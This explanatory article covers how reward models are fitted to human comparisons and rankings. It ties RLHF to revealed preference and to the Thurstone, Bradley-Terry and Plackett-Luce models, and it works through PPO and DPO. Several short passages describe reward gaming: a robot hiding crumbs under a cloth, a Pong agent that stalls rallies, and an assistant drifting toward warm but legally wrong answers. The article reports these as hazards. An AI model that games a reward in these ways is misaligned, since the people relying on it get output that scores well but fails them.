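# Learning rewards from human comparisons and rankings, and what choices reveal about values

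## What does it mean to learn a reward from human judgements?

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives a number to each thing an AI system might do. Engineers fit it to human judgements of the form "this one is better than that one", and then train the system to behave in ways that get high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has become a standard way of training AI assistants. Its central step is to infer what people want from their choices, which economists have studied since the 1930s under the name of revealed preference.

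In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts to collect more reward in future. In chess the reward is easy to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most of what people want from machines has no such simple score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to express "a clean table" in camera pixels and joint angles. A designer could instead reward the robot for having fewer crumbs in the camera's view, but the robot could then get the highest score by draping a cloth over the crumbs.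 Christiano and colleagues warned that simple hand-made rewards often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying the person who wrote the reward.

The difficulty is even clearer with language. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert compares asking for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish with asking who the president of the United States is. The factual question has a right answer that a program could check, but the poem doesn't, so someone has to read two poems and say which is better.

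A designer who cannot describe the goal might still be able to demonstrate it. Given recordings of an expert, a program can copy the expert's behaviour (imitation learning) or infer a reward that would explain it (inverse reinforcement learning). Both methods need someone who can do the task. People have trouble steering a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own, but they can often tell which of two video clips comes closer to a backflip. Having a person reward every action directly would take too much human time, because reinforcement learning systems learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So Christiano and colleagues collected judgements on a small sample of behaviour, fitted a function that predicts them, and used the function to score everything else.

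Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives a reason for asking people to compare outputs instead of grading them: an evaluator cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text but can reliably say that one response is better than another. "Reliably" is a strong word, but the contrast is fair. Seven out of ten means different things to strict and lenient markers, and the same marker's standards may drift over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains comparisons were easier for people to give and just as useful for learning their preferences.

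### Three answers to one question

Suppose a tenant tells an AI assistant that their landlord is keeping their deposit because of a stain on the carpet, and asks what to do. The assistant produces three answers. Answer A is short and is mostly a letter ready to send. Answer B is long and explains the tenant's legal position, including exceptions. Answer C is warm and reassuring, suggests talking to the landlord, and gets one point of law wrong. The assistant's developer shows these answers to an annotator, a person hired to judge outputs, and asks which is best.

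An annotator who picks answer A over answer B makes a pairwise comparison. An annotator who puts three answers in order, say A, then B, then C, makes a ranking. A ranking of three answers contains three pairwise comparisons (A over B, A over C, B over C), and longer rankings contain many more, so ranking is a quick way to gather data. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists some projects that ask for a choice between two responses, some that ask for a ranking of a group, and some that collect both scores and rankings. Some projects also let annotators decline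 to choose. The people who judged video clips for Christiano and colleagues could mark two clips as equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. Pairs they couldn't compare were left out of the data.

The assistant follows a policy, the rule that determines what a system does in each situation. For the tenant's question, this policy gives every possible answer some probability, and A, B and C were sampled from those probabilities. (In economics a policy is a tax rate or a regulation, as Rawat and Rust point out, so the word is easy to misread when reading the two literatures together.) A reward function gives each answer a number, perhaps 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and training changes the policy so that answers with high numbers become more probable.

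A reward model is a reward function fitted to human judgements. It is useful because it can immediately score answers from the policy that no annotator has seen. Ouyang and colleagues trained a policy in a sequence of steps that many later projects have followed. Contractors first wrote good answers for the policy to imitate, then ranked answers that it produced. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings and trained the policy to score well on it.

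A reward function resembles the utility function that economists use to describe someone's preferences. Both give each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options, but a reward function serves as a target for a machine. The term "reward" comes from the study of animal conditioning, and "utility" comes from attempts to weigh human goods against each other. As Lambert puts it, RLHF presupposes that these ideas converge.

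Two utility functions can rank A, B and C in the same order but give them different values. Suppose one function assigns them 10, 9 and 0, and another assigns 10, 1 and 0. The two functions have the same ordinal information, which is only the order of the options. Their cardinal information, which also includes the relative sizes of the gaps, is different. B is nearly as good as A under the first function but hardly better than C under the second. These gaps matter when chance is involved. Suppose a person can have either B for certain or a coin toss between A and C, and chooses whichever has the higher average utility. They would take B under the first function (9 against 5) and the coin toss under the second (5 against 1).

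Training raises the average reward of the answers a policy samples, so the developer needs to know how much better one answer is than another, as well as which is better. One annotator's ranking of three answers gives only the order. Developers usually estimate the size of the differences from how often people prefer one answer to another, assuming the Bradley-Terry model.

### The shopper and the annotator

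Economists can infer what people want, without asking them, from what they choose when other options are available. If a shopper buys apples when pears cost the same, an economist infers that the shopper prefers apples to pears. This is a revealed preference, in the sense of the theory that Paul Samuelson began in 1938. The inference depends as much on the rejected options as on the purchase, since buying apples from a stall that sells only apples reveals very little. An annotator who picks A when B was also shown supplies data of the same form. For behaviour that unfolds over time, Rawat and Rust draw a closer connection, presenting inverse reinforcement learning and the econometrics of sequential choices as two traditions working on the same problem.

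The shopper eats the apples, but the annotator who prefers A to B doesn't live with the result, because the tenant is the one who will send the letter and could lose the deposit. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, gave them written instructions, and asked them to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt intended. The contractors could not see how an answer would be used, and the researchers acknowledged that a contractor might misread what a prompt's writer meant.

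The instructions changed between stages of the project. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person might rank the comforting answer C above B under the earlier rule and below B under the later one, because of C's legal mistake, without having changed their mind. A ranking therefore depends on the annotator, how they imagine the user, and whoever wrote the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this, describing their system as aligned partly to the labellers' preferences and partly to their own as researchers. Lambert and colleagues leave open whether hired annotators follow their instructions or fall back on what they personally value.

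The contrast is not sharp. People also shop for their families and buy presents, and annotators are sometimes asked to choose as if for themselves. The guidelines for the InstructGPT evaluations told them to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive. But annotators, unlike shoppers, mostly don't bear the consequences of a bad choice.

Economists and engineers also want the inferred preference for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict what people will do, or to assess welfare, meaning whether people end up better or worse off. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been high and has varied too little for past records to show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used the estimates to predict what would happen under other rates. In machine learning,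 the inferred reward goes to an optimiser, a procedure that searches for behaviour with the highest score. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) contrasts a marketing analyst, who studies coupon redemptions to predict the response to a new offer, with an engineer, who watches expert helicopter pilots to extract a reward that a learning algorithm can use to reproduce their flying. Rawat calls economics an "inference culture" and reinforcement learning a "control culture".

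How much harm an error does depends on what the learned function is used for. A utility function that overrates a few odd products will spoil a few forecasts, but a reward model that overrates a few odd answers can spoil the assistant, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, and it will end up giving those answers. If annotators favoured the warm tone of C, the reward model might score warmth highly wherever it occurs, and the trained assistant might then comfort every tenant at length while getting the law wrong. Lambert and colleagues use the name "reward model" to mark it as a target for optimisation and to avoid suggesting that it accurately represents human values.

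A reward can therefore work in training and still be useless for judging whether anyone is better off. Rawat argues from an economist's perspective that optimising for preferences counts as welfare analysis only if there are separate grounds for treating the learned numbers as somebody's utility.

### Three recurring questions

In both fields, any set of choices raises the same questions of whether some utility function fits the data, whether it is the only one that does, and whether it represents what the person values.

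An annotator who judges the tenant's answers two at a time may prefer A to B, B to C, and then C to A. No assignment of numbers fits all three judgements, because A would need a higher number than itself. This could mean that the annotator has no utility function over these answers, or that one of the judgements was a slip. A single ranking of all three answers would not reveal such a cycle, because a ranking cannot contain one. Economists test whether a utility function fits the choices. Developers of reward models generally assume that one exists, allow for random slips, and take the numbers that fit best, so they get a reward model whether or not the annotator was consistent.

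If one utility fits, many others usually do too. The ranking A, B, C is compatible with utilities of 10, 9 and 0 and also with 10, 1 and 0, which give opposite advice about the coin toss. The ranking also doesn't settle where D belongs. Rawat and Rust count the fact that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour among the problems that economics and machine learning share. A reward or utility is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind in question, together with the model's assumptions, would leave only one candidate. Some differences between candidates are harmless. For example, adding 5 to every answer's utility changes neither the order nor the choice between B and the coin toss. Stretching one gap and shrinking another can change that choice, and the ranking doesn't show the developer which gaps are right.

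Even if only one utility fits every judgement, it may miss what the annotator cares about. Someone who consistently puts C first may mistakenly believe that its legal advice is sound. This person values the tenant getting the money back, and C does not help with that. "Value" here has its ordinary meaning of something a person cares about. In reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward, and Lambert observes that papers on RLHF do not always distinguish the two.

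Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the more basic doubt of whether annotators have a preference about the responses at all. RLHF assumes that they do and that the task captures it. But someone who has to compare two routine greetings will tick a box whether or not they care. And annotators who all look for the most "helpful" answer may take the word to mean actionable, informative or emotionally supportive, which in the tenant's case would lead them to A, B and C respectively. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the assumptions hold reasonably well where annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and work with a form that does not distort the answer. They think many tasks with a clear difference in quality meet those conditions. They are mainly concerned about judgements of harm, political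 neutrality or controversial advice, where people are more likely to make up their minds on the spot.

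## How is a reward fitted to comparisons and rankings?

Suppose the developer of the tenant's assistant collects 100 comparisons of answer A with answer B, and annotators prefer A in 80 of them. In 100 comparisons of B with C, they prefer B in 75. Nobody compares A with C. To turn these counts into three scores, the developer must assume something about why the judgements vary, because the distances between the scores are estimated from how often one answer beats another.

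### Noisy impressions

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out this idea in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) for qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. A person's impression of how good a specimen is varies from one viewing to the next. Thurstone gave each specimen a scale position S, which is its most common impression, and a spread σ, which is the standard deviation of the impressions around S. Someone comparing two specimens forms an impression of each and reports that the one with the higher impression is better.

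He defined the scale so that the impressions of any one specimen follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The difference between two such impressions is then normal too, which gives his law:

S(A) − S(B) = z × √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B))

Here z is the proportion of wins converted to standard deviations (0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80%), and ρ is the correlation between the two impressions in a single judgement. ρ is positive if a judge in a generous mood overrates both specimens, and negative if one fine specimen makes the other look worse.

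The full law has too many unknowns to solve, so Thurstone described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, the impressions are uncorrelated and all the spreads are equal. With that spread as the unit, the gap is √2 × z. This puts A 1.19 above B and B 0.95 above C, so A should beat C about 93.5% of the time.

Thurstone had in mind one observer who judges each pair many times. Pooling many people's judgements requires another assumption, which he thought safe as long as the group "is not split in some curious way". Eighty wins out of 100 could come from annotators who all waver, or from 80 who firmly prefer A and 20 who firmly prefer B, and the formula gives the same gap in both cases. A high score also doesn't mean that an answer is correct. In a companion paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone noted that his proportions count similar judgements,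 because no outside standard of correctness exists. If most annotators miss the legal mistake in C, its score will be high.

### Worths and odds

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula in 1952. Each item has a positive number w, its worth, and

P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who proposed it in 1929 for chess players. Bradley came to it through taste tests, where people judge more easily and tire less with only a few samples at a time.

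Only the ratios of worths matter. If A beats B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so A has four times the worth of B. A 75% win rate for B over C gives B three times the worth of C. If C has a worth of 1, then B has 3 and A has 12. The model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 12 to 1, or about 92% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

Developers of reward models use the logarithm of the worth as the reward: r = ln w. The formula then becomes

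P(A beats B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The log-odds of a win equal the difference in reward. The reward gap between A and B is ln 4, or 1.39, and the gap between B and C is ln 3, or 1.10. They add up to a gap of ln 12, or 2.48, between A and C, because multiplying odds means adding their logarithms.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the noise in the difference between two impressions follows a logistic distribution instead of a normal one. The logistic distribution has a similar shape and somewhat heavier tails. The choice makes little practical difference. Bradley reported very similar results from both models, and in the tenant's case they predict that A will be chosen over C 92.3% and 93.5% of the time. Telling those figures apart would take nearly 2,000 comparisons of A with C.

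The prediction for an untried pair depends on the assumption that one number per item is enough. Bradley showed how to check this assumption using a taste test of four versions of a product, in which people made 372 comparisons but never compared the third version with the fourth. The fitted worths were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14, so the third version should beat the fourth about 62% of the time. For the five pairs that people did compare, the predicted counts were so close to the real ones that Bradley saw no reason to doubt the model. In his experience, it usually fitted food and consumer tests well. When it failed, some items often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

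Suppose the developer now compares A with C 100 times, and A wins 80 times instead of the 92 the model predicted. No set of worths reproduces all three counts of 80, 75 and 80. The best fit gives about 74, 69 and 86, missing each count by six. Chance alone would produce a misfit this large less than 1% of the time, so the developer should suspect that the answers differ in more than one way that matters. For example, some annotators might favor C for its warmth when comparing it with the brisk letter in A, but give that warmth less weight when comparing C with B.

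In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the rule to choices among any number of options:

P(choose A from A, B and C) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C))

An annotator who picks the best of the three answers would choose A with probability 12/16, B with 3/16 and C with 1/16. Luce derived the formula from the axiom that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is on offer, so they stay at 4 to 1 with or without C. This condition, known as independence from irrelevant alternatives, characterises Luce's model (Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher, 2017). *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that Luce's original proof needs data on every possible set of options, which most experiments and surveys cannot supply. A later version for pairs needs only the product rule that the odds of A over B, times the odds of B over C, equal the odds of A over C. The calculation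 4 × 3 = 12 assumes this rule. People sometimes violate the axiom, in ways that depend on which options appear together.

### Where the exponential comes from

Economists reached the same formula through random utility models. Daniel McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to find a practical way of analysing choices between separate alternatives. He set out the method in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). The utility of an option is a fixed part plus noise,

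U(A) = r(A) + noise

and the person picks the option with the highest total. The noise for each option is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, for which the probability that the noise falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

The derivation is short. The total for B falls below some level t with probability exp(−w(B)e^(−t)), where w(B) = e^(r(B)), and the same holds for C. The probability density of A's total at t is w(A)e^(−t) × exp(−w(A)e^(−t)). Multiplying these terms gives the density for A landing at t with both rivals below it. Because the exponents add, the product contains only the sum W = w(A) + w(B) + w(C), and integrating over all values of t gives

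P(A is highest) = ∫ w(A)e^(−t) exp(−We^(−t)) dt = w(A) / W

This is Luce's rule, which economists call the multinomial logit formula. With two options it becomes Bradley-Terry, because the difference between two Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution. With normal noise the formula is less simple, and adding C generally changes the odds between A and B. Yellott (1977) examined the link between Luce's rule and Gumbel noise in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, which calls the Gumbel the double exponential distribution.

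In McFadden's account, tastes vary across a population, and as the cost of an alternative changes, people with different tastes switch at different times. The noise is then whatever the analyst cannot see, which need not be indecision. Breitmoser (2018), in *The axiomatic foundation of logit*, derived the formula without assuming a noise distribution. He used Luce's condition and some invariance requirements, for example that relabelling the options changes nothing, but found that typical experiments seem to violate some of these requirements. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, warned that analysts could use, or misuse, the formula without any theory of choice behind it. A developer therefore can't tell from a good fit whether annotators hesitate, disagree with each other or respond to something missing from the data.

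### The loss, and how it moves the scores

With three answers, the developer can work out the scores from the counts. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has judged, so its scores must depend on what an answer contains. Statisticians were basing scores on an item's features long before RLHF. The *Bradley Terry model* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes a version by A. Springall in which the logarithm of an item's worth is a weighted sum of its measured features. Once the weights have been estimated from the data, they can be used to score any new item whose features are known.

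A reward model for text uses a language model to summarize each prompt and answer as a list of numbers, called features. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the length of this list for several models, including 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, fitting the weights is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Logistic regression is a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Developers usually adjust the language model as well as these weights.

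The fitting procedure looks for the scores under which the judgements that annotators actually made are most probable. The probability of many independent judgements is a product, and taking the logarithm turns it into a sum. Reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise, the loss. For each comparison it is

loss = −ln logistic(r(winner) − r(loser))

When the two scores are equal, the model gives the judgement a probability of one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.22 if the winner's score is higher by ln 4, and rises to 1.61 if it is lower by ln 4.

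Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. Let p be the probability that the model assigned to the judgement. The slope of the loss is −(1 − p) with respect to the winner's score and +(1 − p) with respect to the loser's. Each step therefore raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, proportional to 1 − p. The change is largest when the model gave the judgement a low probability, and it shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1.

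Suppose all three answers start at 0 and the step size is 0.01. Every p is one half, so A's 80 wins over B give an upward push of 40 and its 20 losses a downward push of 10, for a net push of +30. B gets −30 from the same comparisons and +25 from its comparisons with C, for a net push of −5, and C gets −25. Multiplying by the step size puts A at 0.30, B at −0.05 and C at −0.25. The steps continue until the pushes cancel. When the gap between A and B is ln 4, each of A's 80 wins pushes it up by 0.2 and each of its 20 losses pushes it down by 0.8, so both total 16. The final scores are 1.29, −0.10 and −1.19. Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, so these are equivalent to 2.48, 1.10 and 0.

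If A had won all 100 comparisons, the scores would drift apart for as long as training went on, because the pushes would shrink but never cancel. Bradley treated such cases separately, because the estimated worth of an item that always loses is zero. He rarely met them in food testing, but they are normal in language data, where a given pair of answers often gets a single judgement, which is unanimous by definition. The gaps usually stay finite because answers share the network's weights. A step that raises A's score also raises the scores of other answers with similar features, and some of those answers lose their comparisons. Developers can also stop training early or penalise large scores.

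### Rankings, whole or in pairs

In 1975 the statistician Robin Plackett applied Luce's rule to complete orderings. In the Plackett-Luce model, an annotator picks the best answer by Luce's rule, removes it, and repeats this with the remaining answers until none are left. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is the probability of choosing A first (12/16) times the probability of then choosing B over C (3/4), or about 0.56. The fitted worths determine the probability of each of the six possible rankings.

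| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12/16 × 3/4 | 0.563 |
| A, C, B | 12/16 × 1/4 | 0.188 |
| B, A, C | 3/16 × 12/13 | 0.173 |
| C, A, B | 1/16 × 12/15 | 0.050 |
| B, C, A | 3/16 × 1/13 | 0.014 |
| C, B, A | 1/16 × 3/15 | 0.013 |

The probabilities of the three rankings that put A above B add up to 0.80, the same as A's win rate against B in the original comparisons. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) describes Plackett-Luce as the random utility model with Gumbel noise, in which every answer gets one noisy utility and the annotator ranks the answers by those utilities. The two numbers match because this model reduces to Bradley-Terry for any pair of answers.

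A developer can compute a single loss for a whole ranking. For the ranking A, B, C, this loss is −ln(12/16) − ln(3/4), or about 0.58. It is often easier to split the ranking into pairs and apply the pairwise loss to each. A ranking of k answers gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs. This method also approaches the right scores as rankings accumulate, because each pair has the right win rate under the model.

The pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence, however. Once an annotator has put A above B and B above C, A must be above C, so the third pair adds nothing. Treating the three pairs as separate judgements means assuming that annotators could have answered in a circle, which has a probability of about 9% under the fitted scores.

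Counting every pair in a ranking as an independent comparison makes the data look more plentiful than they are. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the three pairs in a ranking of three equally good answers carry as much information about their scores as 2⅓ independent comparisons, and the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine such answers carry only as much as about 12. Ranking is still an efficient use of an annotator's attention, but a developer who counts 36 comparisons will put too much trust in the fitted scores.

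### Choosing the next question

The prediction that A beats C 92% of the time is an estimate. After n comparisons of one pair, the variance of the estimated gap is roughly 1 / (n × p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate. The standard error is 0.25 for the gap between A and B, 0.23 for the gap between B and C, and 0.34 for their sum, the gap between A and C. A 95% confidence interval for A's win rate over C runs from about 86% to 96%.

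The quantity p(1 − p) also shows how much the developer would learn from a further comparison. It peaks at 0.25 for evenly matched answers and falls towards zero as the result becomes certain. Thurstone similarly gave a proportion of 0.99 less weight than one of 0.55 when he combined proportions into a scale. Liu and colleagues give the general formula for a reward with many features. Under this formula, a comparison is informative when its result is uncertain and the two answers have very different features.

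The best question also depends on what the developer wants to know. Under D-optimality, a common criterion, the best question is the one that most shrinks the whole region of plausible scores. Here that is another comparison of A with B, or of B with C, because the result of A against C is too predictable. But if the developer cares only about the gap between A and C, comparing those two directly is better. One such comparison would reduce the variance of that gap by 0.8%, against about 0.5% for either of the others.

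Choosing questions in this way is called active querying. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, developed methods for it in robotics, where human time is expensive and a single comparison reveals little. An answer to a two-way question can carry at most one bit of information. He had the robot ask the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = (uncertainty about the answer now) − (average uncertainty if the reward function were known)

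The second term matters because a question can have an uncertain answer without being useful. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that annotators reward brevity or legal detail. Under the first reward function, A beats B 90% of the time, and under the second it loses 90% of the time. The overall forecast is 50%, and the annotator's choice provides about 0.53 bits of information on average about which reward function is right. Now take two responses that differ only in a synonym, where both reward functions give each response a 50% chance of winning. The overall forecast is again 50%, but the gain is zero because neither choice would help to decide between the reward functions.

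To calculate the gain, a developer needs to know which reward functions remain plausible, but a trained neural network supplies only one. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, but in some tasks this made the results worse. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) estimates uncertainty only for the network's last layer, which has about 512 numbers in the paper's language model. The method picks a promising answer and then a rival for it, favouring strong answers, answers whose chance of winning is very uncertain, or a mixture of the two.

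In 38 runs on a two-dimensional mathematical test function, an even mixture found the best point with the fewest questions. In a separate five-run test on the same function, the method had 44% less error after ten hours than an older active method given the same time. The older method got through only about 850 questions because its calculations slow down as data accumulate, so much of the advantage may come from faster computation. Human judgments are also messier than the answers from a test function. Liu and colleagues add that many designs based on the information formula approximate the reward model locally, and that researchers have not fully studied how good those approximations are for deep networks.

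### How many comparisons are enough?

Detecting a reward gap between two answers takes roughly 100 times as many comparisons when the gap is ten times smaller. With a gap of 1, the better answer wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are typically enough for a 95% interval to exclude a 50% win rate. With a gap of 0.1, the better answer wins 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,500 comparisons.

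Alovisetti and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a fixed set of items. They call a ranking ε-accurate if it misorders only items whose utilities differ by less than ε. They assume the noise is independent, with a variance of at most V and a log-concave distribution, such as the normal, logistic or Gumbel. When each observation is a complete ranking, their method needs about V/ε² observations, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The number of rankings needed grows only logarithmically with the number of items, although longer rankings take annotators more work. Their method breaks rankings into pairs, but it avoids the independence problem by bounding the chance of error for each pair and adding up those chances, which is valid however the pairs are related.

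When annotators name only the best item, the requirement rises to about V/(Pmin × ε²), where Pmin is the probability that the least popular item wins. The data contain little information about an item that almost never wins. In the tenant's case, C would win one time in 16, which multiplies the bound by 16. Pmin cannot exceed one divided by the number of items, so this multiplier is always at least the number of items.

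Earlier work by Aadirupa Saha and Aditya Gopalan had claimed that winner-only data requires fewer samples, about k/ε² for k items. Alovisetti and colleagues attribute the difference to how error is measured. The earlier analysis measured gaps between worths, and the worths of two poor items are both close to zero, so misordering them adds little error. The newer one measures gaps between utilities and treats all pairs alike. The older measure has some merit for training an assistant, because the policy moves towards the best answers and the order of two bad ones may never matter. That order matters more early in training, when a weak policy produces mostly bad answers and has to learn which are less bad.

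A developer can't use either bound to work out how many comparisons a reward model needs. Both bounds apply to a fixed list of items that annotators judge repeatedly, whereas Liu and colleagues stress that a reward model has to score new answers to new prompts. The number of comparisons needed then depends less on how many answers exist than on how many features the reward uses, and on whether the comparisons vary those features enough to separate their effects. For example, if the longer answer is always the warmer one, a developer can't tell from even ten thousand comparisons whether annotators prefer length or warmth.

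## How are reward models trained and tested in practice?

Liu and colleagues divide standard RLHF into two stages. The developer first fits a reward to comparisons, then trains the policy against that reward.

### From comparisons to a policy

The starting model has already learned to imitate good answers. Annotators compare several of its answers to each prompt, and sometimes also rate how much better the winner is. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its assistant Claude. He adds that almost everyone reduces such ratings to a winner and a loser before fitting the reward model, which discards the size of the difference.

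The reward model usually begins as a copy of the same language model. The developer replaces its last layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number, then trains the network with the Bradley-Terry loss. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change this loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

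In the second stage, developers often train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so developers also subtract a penalty from the score:

training reward = r(answer) − β × ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability of the answer under the current policy, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps it close to the kinds of answer on which they had fitted the reward model.

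Suppose the starting model gives the tenant answer A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%, and the fitted rewards are 2.48, 1.10 and 0. The policy with the highest average training reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is that answer's fitted reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model.

| Answer | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
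|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 63% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 24% | 8% |
| C | 50% | 13% | 2% |

### Robots, summaries and instructions

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that this approach needs only a practical amount of human work. They trained programs on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games without giving them the true score. People compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair. The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the researchers put the clips' total scores into the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which one a person would prefer. They assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of preferring either clip could not exceed 95%.

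With about 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, human judgements worked better than the true score because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, which had no ready-made score.

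Results were poor when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced a program that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped, because people could then judge new behaviour as it appeared.

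Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the improvement came from writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to human-written ones about 65% of the time. Collecting the data took annotators thousands of hours.

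Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general instructions, with rankings for about 33,000 prompts. When they shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, because each answer appeared in several closely related pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt in a single step. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Scores on some standard language tests fell after the training, but the researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text back in.

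### Training on comparisons without a separate reward model

PPO takes a lot of computation for language models, because the policy has to keep generating answers during training and the developer has to train several large networks. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and the penalised objective.

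For one prompt, the objective is the average of r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's answers y. The derivation starts by defining a candidate policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z

Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, the rule used for the table above.

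PPO starts with a reward and looks for π*. DPO uses the equation in the other direction, so that any policy π implies a reward of β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a constant for the prompt. That constant involves Z, which would be hopeless to compute because it sums over every possible text. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels:

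P(A beats B) = logistic(β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π₀(B)))

In the table's β = 1 column, A's probability is 3.16 times its starting value and B's is 0.79 times. The ratio of these is 4, matching the odds of 80 wins to 20. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the formula's probabilities, so each step increases the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The step is largest when the implied rewards put the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

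"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and did as well or better on summaries and short dialogues. The paper also proved that, under mild conditions, DPO's formula for the reward can represent every reward function that the Bradley-Terry model allows, up to a constant for each prompt.

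The two methods share an ideal solution, but they can give different results when data are limited. The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has changed from its starting value. Halving the probabilities of both A and B leaves the loss unchanged, and the lost probability could go to an answer D that no annotator has seen. Basic DPO never scores D, whereas with PPO the policy would produce D during training and the reward model would score it, though perhaps wrongly.

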